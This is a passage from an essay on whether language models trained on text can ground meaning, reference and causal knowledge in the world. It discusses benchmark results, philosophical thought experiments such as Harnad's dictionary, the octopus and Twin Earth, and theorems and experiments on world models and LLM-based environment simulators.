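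A free list shows only what comes to mind first, not everything someone knows. A model that lists "law" and "fairness" for "justice" may still have learned that injustice makes people angry. The experiment shows a real difference in how models and people use abstract words, but it gives little support to the claim that text leaves out how those words relate to experience.

### Questions with right answers

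Factual questions are a better test of what models know about the physical world. For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people should be able to answer by imagining an experience. Examples include whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. All the questions were in words, so text-only models could answer them too.

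The study included four pairs of models, each consisting of a text-only model and an image-trained model built on top of it. These pairs isolate the effect of training on images much better than a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Training on images improved the scores by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people.

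The overall scores conceal a large difference between the senses.

| | Trained on images | Visual questions | Hearing, touch, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen-Max | No | 61% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 59% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 60% | 92% |

The best text-only models answered questions about taste, smell and touch about as well as people did. This is nearly the opposite of what the omission claim would predict. Evidently people write enough about food, materials and sounds for a model to learn that pineapples have rough skin and that corn is rarely bitter.

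The comparison has some weaknesses. The human score came from seven graduate students, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested candidate questions, which the researchers selected and edited. The questions also require broad comparisons, and none of the examples tests the kind of detail that a cook or a carpenter learns by practice, such as how dough feels when it is ready.

Before any extra training, GPT-4o-mini answered 84% of the non-visual questions correctly, although its ratings of words for taste had a correlation of only 0.36 with people's. This supports the view that much of the knowledge tested in the rating experiment was already in the model but didn't show in its ratings.

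The visual questions were harder mainly because many required working out the result of turning, folding or moving something. One asks which way the opening of a "7" faces after it rotates 45 degrees anticlockwise. Text describes the shape of a 7 and explains rotation, so the model is more likely to have trouble combining these facts than to have never received them. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions, its score on the others rose from 58% to 79%, but it still did much worse than people on the spatial questions. Similar training didn't significantly improve models from the Qwen2 family.

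### Seeing in current models

Most of the models in that study date from 2024, and the best models have improved a great deal since. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of tasks that people find easy. They gave 18 models 544 questions, some with images. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question.

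Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. Because the 73% is a share of the errors and depends partly on how many questions involve images, it doesn't mean that models usually fail to recognise what is in a picture.

Other recent tests had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models are consistently weak on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models at 522 visual tasks, which is about two thirds of all first attempts if every model tried every task. Faulty reasoning caused only 5% of the failures. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it was facing. In another 41%, it failed to infer something the picture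 didn't show, such as a person's intention or the number of objects hidden behind an obstacle.

The omission claim can't explain the models' errors about visible things. The steam is in the picture of the mugs, and the models have learned from enormous numbers of images, so they had the information both in training and when they answered. The claim better fits their failures to infer what is hidden, because those inferences depend on general knowledge of how people and objects behave. But people can't see behind the obstacle in these pictures either, and the test doesn't show whether the models lacked that knowledge or failed to use it.

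## Whether a text model's words refer to things

A model that correctly answers that pineapples have rough skin may have learned everything that text contains about pineapples. A critic can still claim that its word "pineapple" doesn't refer to any fruit. This reference claim could be true even of a model with all the right internal structure.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner can look up a string of characters, and then the strings that define it, but will only ever find more symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and something outside the system of symbols.

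Harnad thinks only some words need a direct connection to the things they name. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he reports that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But people must learn those 1,000 by recognising and handling the things they name. Blind people can learn about colour from what others tell them because touch and hearing have already given them a starting set of words learned this way. A text-only model has no such set, however much text it is trained on.

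### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whose 2020 argument prompted the theorems about assertions, used a different thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both islanders itself. The argument has five steps.

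1. The octopus has access only to signals and the patterns among them.
2. What a signal means depends on something besides signals, namely what the sender intends to communicate, which often concerns things such as coconuts.
3. Nobody can learn that connection from signals alone.
4. The octopus therefore doesn't know what the signals mean, and a sensitive enough test would expose it.
5. A language model trained on text is in the octopus's position.

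Of Bender and Koller's claims, later models have most challenged the prediction that the octopus would fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and therefore retell the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch.

The models' success doesn't quite refute the original prediction, though. The octopus had overheard only two people, while a model's training text includes catapult designs and descriptions of coconuts. The octopus would probably fail for lack of information, which is the omission claim. An octopus that had tapped every cable in the world might do much better. The comparison also fits the leading models of 2026 less well, because they don't learn from text alone.

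The third step combines the questions of whether a learner can recover relations between meanings from text and whether it can recover what words refer to. Under certain assumptions about speakers, it can recover some relations, such as which sentences entail which. But knowing that "This is a coconut" entails "This is a fruit" doesn't determine what either noun refers to.

No performance could refute the second step, because the disagreement there is about what meaning is. Even if the octopus answered perfectly for fifty years, someone who thinks meaning requires a connection to coconuts could accept every transcript and still hold that the octopus had meant nothing.

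### Structure that fits anything

One reply is that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, so a model that has learned the relations has learned the meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) discuss a version of this reply by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, which works best for logical words. For example, someone who infers "A and B" from the two claims A and B, and infers each claim from "A and B", arguably means *and* by the word "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that high and low voltages in an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without expressing anything.

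Unlike "and", "coconut" names a thing, so the reply has to be that the whole network of relations fits only one arrangement of things in the world. This idea has a classic difficulty.

Bertrand Russell proposed in 1927 that we know only the structure of the physical world, which is how its parts are related, not what the parts are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. In logic, a relation can be any list of pairs, so any collection of the right size can be given any structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

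Suppose the islanders write about a dog called Rex, a cat called Tib and a mouse called Pip. Rex chases Tib, Tib chases Pip, and nothing else chases anything. If the octopus knows only the structure, it knows only that some relation holds from one thing to a second, from the second to a third, and nowhere else. A spoon, a stamp and the moon fit this description equally well, because we can define a relation that holds from the spoon to the stamp, from the stamp to the moon, and nowhere else. So the octopus has learned only that the world contains at least three things.

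Hilary Putnam used a related argument to show that the things words refer to can be reshuffled without changing any sentence's truth value. With the same three animals, "Rex" could refer to Tib, "Tib" to Pip and "Pip" to Rex. To preserve the truth values, "chases" would then have to stand for an invented relation, chases*, which holds only from Tib to Pip and from Pip to Rex.

| Sentence | Reshuffled meaning | Ordinary truth value | Reshuffled truth value |
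|---|---|---|---|
| Rex chases Tib | Tib chases* Pip | True | True |
| Tib chases Pip | Pip chases* Rex | True | True |
| Pip chases Rex | Rex chases* Tib | False | False |
| Rex chases Pip | Tib chases* Rex | False | False |

Longer sentences built with "not", "and" or "every" keep their truth values too. There are six ways to assign three names to three animals, and all six preserve these truth values if we reinterpret "chases" to match.

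More text alone doesn't remove this freedom. If the islanders also report which animals are bigger, the reshuffled reading needs a second invented relation. Rich structure helps only when something fixes the meaning of at least one relation. If "chases" has to mean actual chasing, only the ordinary assignment makes all the sentences true. If Pip also chased Rex, three assignments would work, because the animals would form a circle, but fixing what one name refers to would settle the other two. Similarly, researchers could match words to image categories without paired examples because the images supplied a fixed set of distances.

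The philosopher David Lewis suggested in the 1980s that the world itself helps determine what words refer to. On his view, some properties and relations are more natural than others, and words tend to refer to the most natural ones that fit how people use them. The word "chases" would therefore refer to chasing rather than to chases*, which is less natural. If Lewis was right, this helps a text-trained model as much as a person, because how natural a property is doesn't depend on who is speaking. But it doesn't help when two readings are equally natural. Turning an Othello board through 180 degrees changes neither the rules nor the starting position, so no one could tell from even a perfect record of legal play which of two opposite corners is A1.

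A few anchor points can break such ties. Harnad's 1,000 words would do much more, because many of them would presumably describe properties and relations, and definitions built from them could connect other words to things. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what "zebra" refers to.

Putnam doubted that anchors would settle what words refer to. If we add the statement that "Rex" refers to whatever causes people to say "Rex", we can reinterpret "causes" so that the statement is true even if "Rex" refers to something else. The usual reply is that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone states it. Putnam's argument applies to people as much as to models, so if our words refer to things, something besides structure must connect them. The question is whether a text-trained model has that too.

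### Borrowing reference from other speakers

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Putnam developed the most influential account of this connection. In Kripke's account, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to that person while believing almost nothing true about him. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart.

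Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this account to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell one of their examples, in which Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. A language model could learn Peano's name from the same page. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that models learn from "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", not just forms. The octopus's signals also have such a history, so on this view its word "coconut" might refer to coconuts.

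Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2023) imagines two physically identical systems that communicate only in text, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. In his example, the word "water" refers to H₂O when the system on Earth uses it and to XYZ when the other does. If the same holds for language models, no probe of a network's representations could determine what its words refer to, because that depends partly on things outside the network.

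*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives the relations inside a model a larger role. It suggests that if a model's states refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in how words relate to each other, and training turns those traces into stable numerical relations. Newman's objection still applies to those relations taken alone, so any reference must also depend on their causal history.

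Kripke also required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker who passed it on, a condition that models may not meet. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention would have to be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They acknowledge that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they also see none that models can't.

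### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that meaning requires intentions and that language models lack the right kind. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant. They argue that when a model produces the same sentence without an intention, there is no fact about which kind of bat the word means.

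Their case about human speakers is fairly persuasive, but their reasons for thinking that models lack intentions are weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning it has. That is true of static word vectors and of a network's input layer, but later layers add information from the surrounding text. They also argue that, because training only teaches models to predict tokens, any intention a model had would be to predict tokens. But the task a model is trained on doesn't reveal the mechanism it learns for doing it, as Scott Alexander's comparison with evolution showed.

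They also argue, more generally, that any set of vectors allows many interpretations. This is true, but it is also true of patterns of brain activity, so it can't show that only models lack meaning.

They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, including the statistics of the text, a model trained on English* would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for meaning rather than meaning itself.

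But such a community is hard to construct. If "rain" meant bread in English*, people would need some other reason to write it so often near "umbrella". Either the new meanings must be contrived, like chases*, or the speakers must live in a very different world. Even if such a community existed, Mandelkern and Linzen could say the two models' words referred to different things, as the same word can on Earth and Twin Earth.

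Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that model outputs seem meaningful and are useful. They compare these outputs to a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by will read the trail as English without thinking that the ant said anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and they think reading a chatbot's answers the same way often gives people new knowledge. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is different because the copier preserves a text whose meaning came from Carson's intentions, whereas a language model mostly writes sentences that nobody intended.

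The comparison with an ant leaves out why chatbot answers are often useful. An ant's trail would be true only by luck, but a model's answers are often true because training has shaped them to fit what people write about the world. Anyone proposing a theory of meaning for models has to decide how much this difference matters.

### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière think it matters a great deal. They first posted their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in 2023 and published the final version in a philosophy journal in February 2026. The title adapts the name of Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks that compute with vectors. The paper argues only that a model's internal states and outputs can be about things, not that models understand language or are conscious.

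They distinguish five kinds of grounding that other writers often run together.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A sensory or motor representation, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The concept that another speaker is using |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

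Only referential grounding connects a system's representations directly to things in the world. An image of a dog is another representation, so linking the word "dog" to it leaves open what connects the image to dogs. "The Vector Grounding Problem" makes the same objection to Harnad's own solution, which connects symbols to sensory representations.

They take two conditions for reference from theories that philosophers developed for animal minds. First, an internal state must carry information about something because of a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't enough, because every effect carries information about its cause, and because a representation must be able to be wrong. So the second condition is that evolution or learning must have selected the state for carrying that information, which makes carrying it the state's function. Hearts have the function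 of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. Likewise, some visual neurons have the function of detecting edges, so when one fires at an illusory edge, it misrepresents what is there.

Language models plausibly meet the first condition, because the people who wrote their training text interact with the world. This connection is indirect, but most people also have only an indirect connection to enriched uranium, and they can still refer to it.

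The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on the stage of training in which people compare a model's answers. Suppose they always prefer the more truthful answer. Training then strengthens the internal states that help to produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Those states therefore have the function of tracking the relevant facts, even if the model sometimes gets them wrong. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can have the same effect in limited domains. For example, Othello-GPT's representation of the board developed because it helped to predict legal moves.

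The argument from judges has a gap, because judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all believed that bats are blind, training would favour that answer. It would then be unclear whether the model's states had the function of tracking bats or of tracking the judges' opinions. Automatic checks avoid this problem in some areas. When a model is rewarded because its program ran correctly, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

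On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether a network's states refer to anything depends on the network's history. If an untrained network started out, by chance, with exactly the same weights as a trained model, it would give the same answers, but they hold that its states would not refer to anything, because no process had selected them. Even a little further training could begin to change that.

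It also follows that a model's words can refer to things without the model having senses or a body, because a text-only model can meet both conditions. Adding a camera or a robot isn't enough either, because it doesn't by itself give a system the right history. In a robot called SayCan, for example, a language model breaks instructions into steps that other software carries out. The model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body contributes nothing to what the model's words refer to.

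Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, has states that refer to things, because it was selected only for matching. This is hard to reconcile with their view of Othello-GPT, which was selected only for predicting moves. If tracking the board is the best way to predict moves, detecting dogs is surely a good way to match pictures of dogs with captions about them.

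Since publishing the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière have pointed to newer robot models that learn from images, language and movement together. Training selects some of these models' states because those states help the robot act successfully, which is much closer to how animals acquire representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that AI models might represent features of the world that don't correspond to any human concept.

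### Descent from the world or contact with it

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (May 2026), Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student at the University of Bucharest, argued that this kind of history isn't enough. He compares a language model to a frog that catches flies. On the standard theory, the frog's detector refers to flies because frogs with bad detectors went hungry. The frog itself benefits from being right. A language model is selected for producing text that people approve of, so he thinks its connection to the world only derives from theirs.

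He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops responding when the fly leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but putting out a fire changes nothing in the model. He compares a model to an AI-generated picture of a cat, which has the right structure but didn't come from any particular cat.

Cojocariu's best example is a group of settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use words differently, because "outside" now means somewhere without breathable air. He calls the model a map of Earth carried to Mars, "connected to nothing underfoot". It might keep suggesting that the settlers step outside for fresh air until it was trained on text they had written.

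The example shows that a model's knowledge can go out of date, but it doesn't show that its words fail to refer. A map of Earth is still a map of Earth after someone takes it to Mars. If the model's "outside" carries assumptions about Earth, its words seem to be connected to Earth, which is what the causal theory predicts. Coupling is also too strict a requirement for reference in general, because we can talk about Aristotle even though nobody alive is causally coupled to him in the way a frog is to a fly.

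Cojocariu replies that people build their language on experience. A child learns to recognise dogs, then learns the word, and only later learns to use it in sentences such as "Dogs are mammals." He thinks this order can't be reversed, so adding a camera to a language model wouldn't help. Harnad is more open on this point. He writes in Skywritings that a language model that was also an independent robot, able to recognise and handle things, "would have a shot at it".

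### A thinker without senses

Chalmers disputes the argument that language models can't really think because they have no senses. He rejects its assumption that real thought requires senses. As a counterexample, he describes a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had any senses or even mental imagery. The 11th-century philosopher Avicenna had imagined something similar, a man created floating in the air who can't see or feel anything but still knows that he exists.

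Chalmers starts with a being that thinks only about arithmetic. We can apparently conceive of it without contradiction, and he argues that it is therefore possible unless there is a special reason to think otherwise. He considers several such reasons and finds that the evidence supports only weaker claims. For example, some concepts, such as red, may depend on the senses, but it is much less plausible that "two" does.

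A pure thinker could also think about itself, logic and causes. It could wonder whether something outside it was causing its thoughts, and form hypotheses about quantities that obey certain laws. Newman's objection implies that such hypotheses would be nearly empty if they described only structure. Chalmers can avoid this because he grants the thinker concepts of cause and law, but he has to assume it can have them without experience of the world.

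He concedes that pure thinkers would have serious limits. They couldn't fully grasp red, pain or loudness, or what it is to walk, dance or ride a bicycle. They might understand space only mathematically. Without a connection to Barack Obama or water, they could arguably think about either only by description.

A being that could also send and receive text would overcome some of these limits. It could acquire the concepts of Obama and water from other speakers, as most people acquire the concept of Obama from the news. It would still understand "red" only partially. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived only in a black-and-white room.

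He argues only that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking or referring to things, not that they actually think. The argument depends heavily on what we can conceive of, and a critic who believes that meaning comes from sensory experience may deny that a being without senses is really thinking about arithmetic. But the critic then needs a reason beyond the intuition that symbols alone can't be enough.

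### What the positions predict

The positions mostly make the same predictions about what a model will do. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a trained network and an accidental duplicate of it behave identically, although only one of them refers to anything. Cojocariu argues that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a model's outputs meaningless but expect people to go on learning from them.

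In their original argument, Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". But such a failure would be hard to attribute to a lack of reference, because missing information or a shortcut could also cause it. The Mars example has a similar problem, because everyone can agree that a model without new information will give outdated advice, whatever they think its words refer to.

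The positions describe a chatbot's answers differently. If the outputs are meaningless, a chatbot that invents a court case hasn't made a false statement, and someone who learns a fact from a chatbot isn't relying on testimony. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that they would then need another way to explain how people gain knowledge from such answers.

A more practical test is how much training a text-only model needs before it can use its knowledge to see or act. If it has the right structure and lacks only a few links between that structure and the world, a small number of examples should be enough. If it has learned only superficial patterns, it should need to learn almost from scratch. Chalmers reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt the representations of text-only models to control a body, with only brief training. This is evidence that much of the useful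 structure was already there. But Harnad could say that the new training made the words refer to things, while Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the words already did.

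## Learning from records compared with learning by acting

Even if a text-only model needs only brief training to control a body, that training still consists of actions and their results. According to the passivity claim, no amount of reading can replace it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Seeing concerns which things usually occur together, such as how often people who take a drug recover, written P(recovery | drug). Doing concerns what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable, such as how often people would recover if everyone received the drug, written P(recovery | do(drug)). Imagining concerns how an actual case would have turned out under different circumstances, such as whether a particular woman who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

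Answers at one level don't generally determine the answers at the next, as in the earlier barometer example. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that, for almost all causal systems, complete data about one level are not enough to answer every question at the next.

### A drug that looks harmful

In a hypothetical example of the problem, a hospital treats 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease, and its doctors give a new drug mostly to the severe cases.

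| | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points in both groups. But in the pooled records, patients who took it recovered less often, because most of them were already severely ill. Severity is a confounder, a cause of both the treatment and the outcome.

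Anyone who knows each patient's severity can correct for this by calculating the recovery rate within each group, then weighting the groups by their size:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity)

With the drug this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, and without it 0.60, so giving the drug to everyone would help.

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. A second hospital, where all the patients are alike and the drug really does lower the recovery rate from 72% to 58%, would produce the same records. No learner, however large, could distinguish the two hospitals using those records alone, no matter how many more patients it read about. It would need other information, such as a note on how the doctors chose whom to treat.

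A randomised trial solves the problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, severity no longer affects the choice, and the pooled records will show recovery rates of about 70% and 60%. The trial works because of how the treatment is chosen, whether or not the learner gives it. The doctors in the first hospital gave the treatments themselves, and a robot that handed out pills by their rule without storing severity would end up with the same misleading figures. Someone who only read the results of the coin-toss trial would get the right answer.

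Even a trial can't answer every question about what would have happened otherwise. Among severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. The drug might save 10 patients in every 100 and harm none. Or it might save 50 and prevent the recovery of the 40 who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities give the same trial results, so among severe patients who took the drug and recovered, anywhere from 20% to 100% may owe their recovery to it.

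### Text that reports experiments

Text contains many results of interventions. Medical journals report trials, manuals explain what a switch does, and programmers post the error message that followed a change. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that next-token prediction can teach a model several things from such text. Suppose a driver writes that her engine kept stalling, that she cleaned the filter, and that the engine then ran smoothly. A model can learn what people do when an engine stalls by predicting the cleaning, and what cleaning a filter does by predicting the smooth running.

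However, the driver had some reason to clean the filter rather than replace the fuel pump, and she may not have mentioned it, so posts like hers can mislead in the same way as the hospital's records. Reports of randomised trials avoid this problem, but they cover only a small part of life.

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues objected that language models are "causal parrots". They argued that a model that correctly states a causal fact is repeating a correlation among sentences in which people have already written the fact down. This may accurately describe where the knowledge comes from, but it applies to people too. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never run a study of it. The objection matters more if models can only repeat causal facts, not work out new ones.

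Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested this in the same year with more than 200,000 problems. Each stated which variables were correlated, and the model had to decide whether a causal claim followed. The 17 models did little better than chance. Fine-tuning helped, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the problems. Models have since become much better at deductive exercises like this one, so these results from old models are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

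Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2023 that passive training can teach a network how to experiment. They trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert that changed variables in a small system, saw which ones affected which, and then used what it had found to raise a target variable. The researchers left out of the training data every system in which one particular variable affected another. They then tested the network by letting it act in systems where that missing link was the most useful one. The network experimented, found the link and used it. It had learned from records alone how to discover causes, but it still had to act to discover this one.

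This result shows that learners can become good experimenters without acting during training, at least in this small world, so that version of the passivity claim is false. The other version is still true, because learners can find a fact only by acting when the records don't contain it, as in the hospital that never recorded severity.

### What a competent agent must know

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long goals must have learned a model of how its environment responds to actions. This world model approximates P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It captures more than the board representations found in Othello networks, which describe a state but not how it changes.

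The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, whose rules don't change over time. The agent always sees the complete state, and every state is reachable from every other. This last condition excludes much of ordinary life, where many changes, such as breaking a cup, can't be undone. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

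The proof extracts the world model from the agent's choices without looking inside it. To illustrate, suppose we want to know how often a shove opens a sticking door. We offer the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- press a red button, then shove the door 100 times and have it open at most 30 times
- press a blue button, then shove the door 100 times and have it open more than 30 times

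A competent agent will press the button that goes with the likelier outcome. If we repeat the offer with a higher or lower number than 30, the agent's choice switches near the number of times it would expect the door to open. Dividing that number by 100 gives an estimate of the probability. Richens and colleagues show that the error of the extracted probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

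For example, if P is 0.3 and the agent is optimal for goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.065 of the truth. For goals of 10,001 steps, it is within 0.0065. If the agent had a failure rate of one half, the estimate would still be within 0.092 at 101 steps. But if P is 0.001, the possible error at 101 steps is more than four times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about such rare events.

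Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model of this kind. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could recover those probabilities from its choices.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

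The theorem starts with an agent that already succeeds, so it doesn't show that text can supply a world model. Similarly, a sailor who reliably reaches port must know something about the currents, but we can't infer that she learned it from charts. If someone showed that a text-trained model could achieve enough long goals in some environment, the theorem would imply that it had a model of that environment, but the theorem gives no reason to expect such success.

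It doesn't support the passivity claim either, because it places no restriction on how the agent learned. In the experiment, the agents learned from a log of random actions, so they didn't have to choose the actions themselves. But random actions avoid confounding, as a coin toss does in a drug trial, so that log is much better evidence about causes than most writing.

The extracted model can also fail to show what causes what. If two things in the environment always change within the same step, the agent can predict both without knowing which one influences the other. Those predictions are enough for it to achieve its goals, but Richens and colleagues say that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge.

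*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also showed that choices between only two sequences of sub-goals are enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

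The extension to partial observation is weaker than it may sound. The goals refer to the real states, not to what the agent observes, so the extension covers even an agent for which every state looks the same. Such an agent can make the right first choice, then move at random until it achieves the goal, without noticing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the world behind them. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

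### Language models as simulators

A more direct test is to have a language model predict what an action will do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used five environments that describe everything in text. The model received the history and an action, such as opening a drawer, and had to produce the environment's reply. They tested existing models, then fine-tuned two small ones on logs of GPT-4o's actions and their results, using 40,000 logs for each of the first three environments in the table and 70,000 for the online shop.

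The middle columns show how often the predicted reply was exactly right. For the last column, an agent carried out a whole task in the simulated environment, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real one. The ratio compares the success rate of these replays with that of agents working directly in the real environment.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Qwen2.5-7B trained on logs | Long-run ratio for Qwen2.5-7B |
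|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| School science | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The fifth environment, which tested single calls to software tools, was even harder. Claude never produced an exact match, and the fine-tuned model produced one 49% of the time.

Claude's scores show that a model not trained on these logs can often predict what an action will do, even when scoring requires an exact match. The large improvement from training on the logs supports the passivity claim if the claim is that ordinary records leave out much of what actions do. If the claim is that learners have to act, the improvement counts against it, because the small models only read about what GPT-4o had done.

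The long-run results are good in the environments with fixed rules, though the household and science simulators also received a full description of the starting state. In the shop, the simulator had to generate search results, which drifted away from the real ones. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for tasks GPT-4o carried out rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

Fidelity also depended on whose actions were in the logs. In the science environment, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's actions had a ratio of 0.49 for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, which tended to do things GPT-4o hadn't. Replacing three quarters of the logs with those of three other agents raised this to 0.81 but lowered the ratio for Claude from 0.87 to 0.75. Like shortest taxi routes and championship games, expert logs rarely show what happens after an unusual move.

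Agents also did better when they could consult a simulator. In the shop, a purchase ends the task, so agents simulated each purchase before making it. With up to four checks, Claude's success rate rose from 61% to 65% and GPT-5's from 51% to about 54%. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 18% to 33% with two checks, but only to 26% with 50. In the science environment, 1,000 simulated successes were about as useful for training new agents as 1,000 real ones.

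In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, training models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with search engines, command lines, phones and other software. Another model scored the largest simulator's predictions against what had really happened. The simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the same model without this training and 58.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Search was by far the hardest domain, at 37.8. These scores are for single predictions made from real histories, so they don't measure how far the simulator drifts over a long run.

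The effect on agents was more impressive. A search agent practised in worlds invented by the simulator, including one in which 430 people had moved to Mars. Its score for collecting facts from the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after practising with a real search engine. But the simulator was told to "tease information without fully answering", which forced the agent to open pages and read them, while real search results often contained the answer. The comparison therefore shows the value of well-designed exercises as much as the quality of the simulation.

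Simulated practice helped much less without detailed instructions. On one test of software tools, the agent's score fell slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5. It rose to 36.1 when each exercise specified the environment's hidden state and the errors to introduce. The researchers had worked out these details from successful runs in real software.

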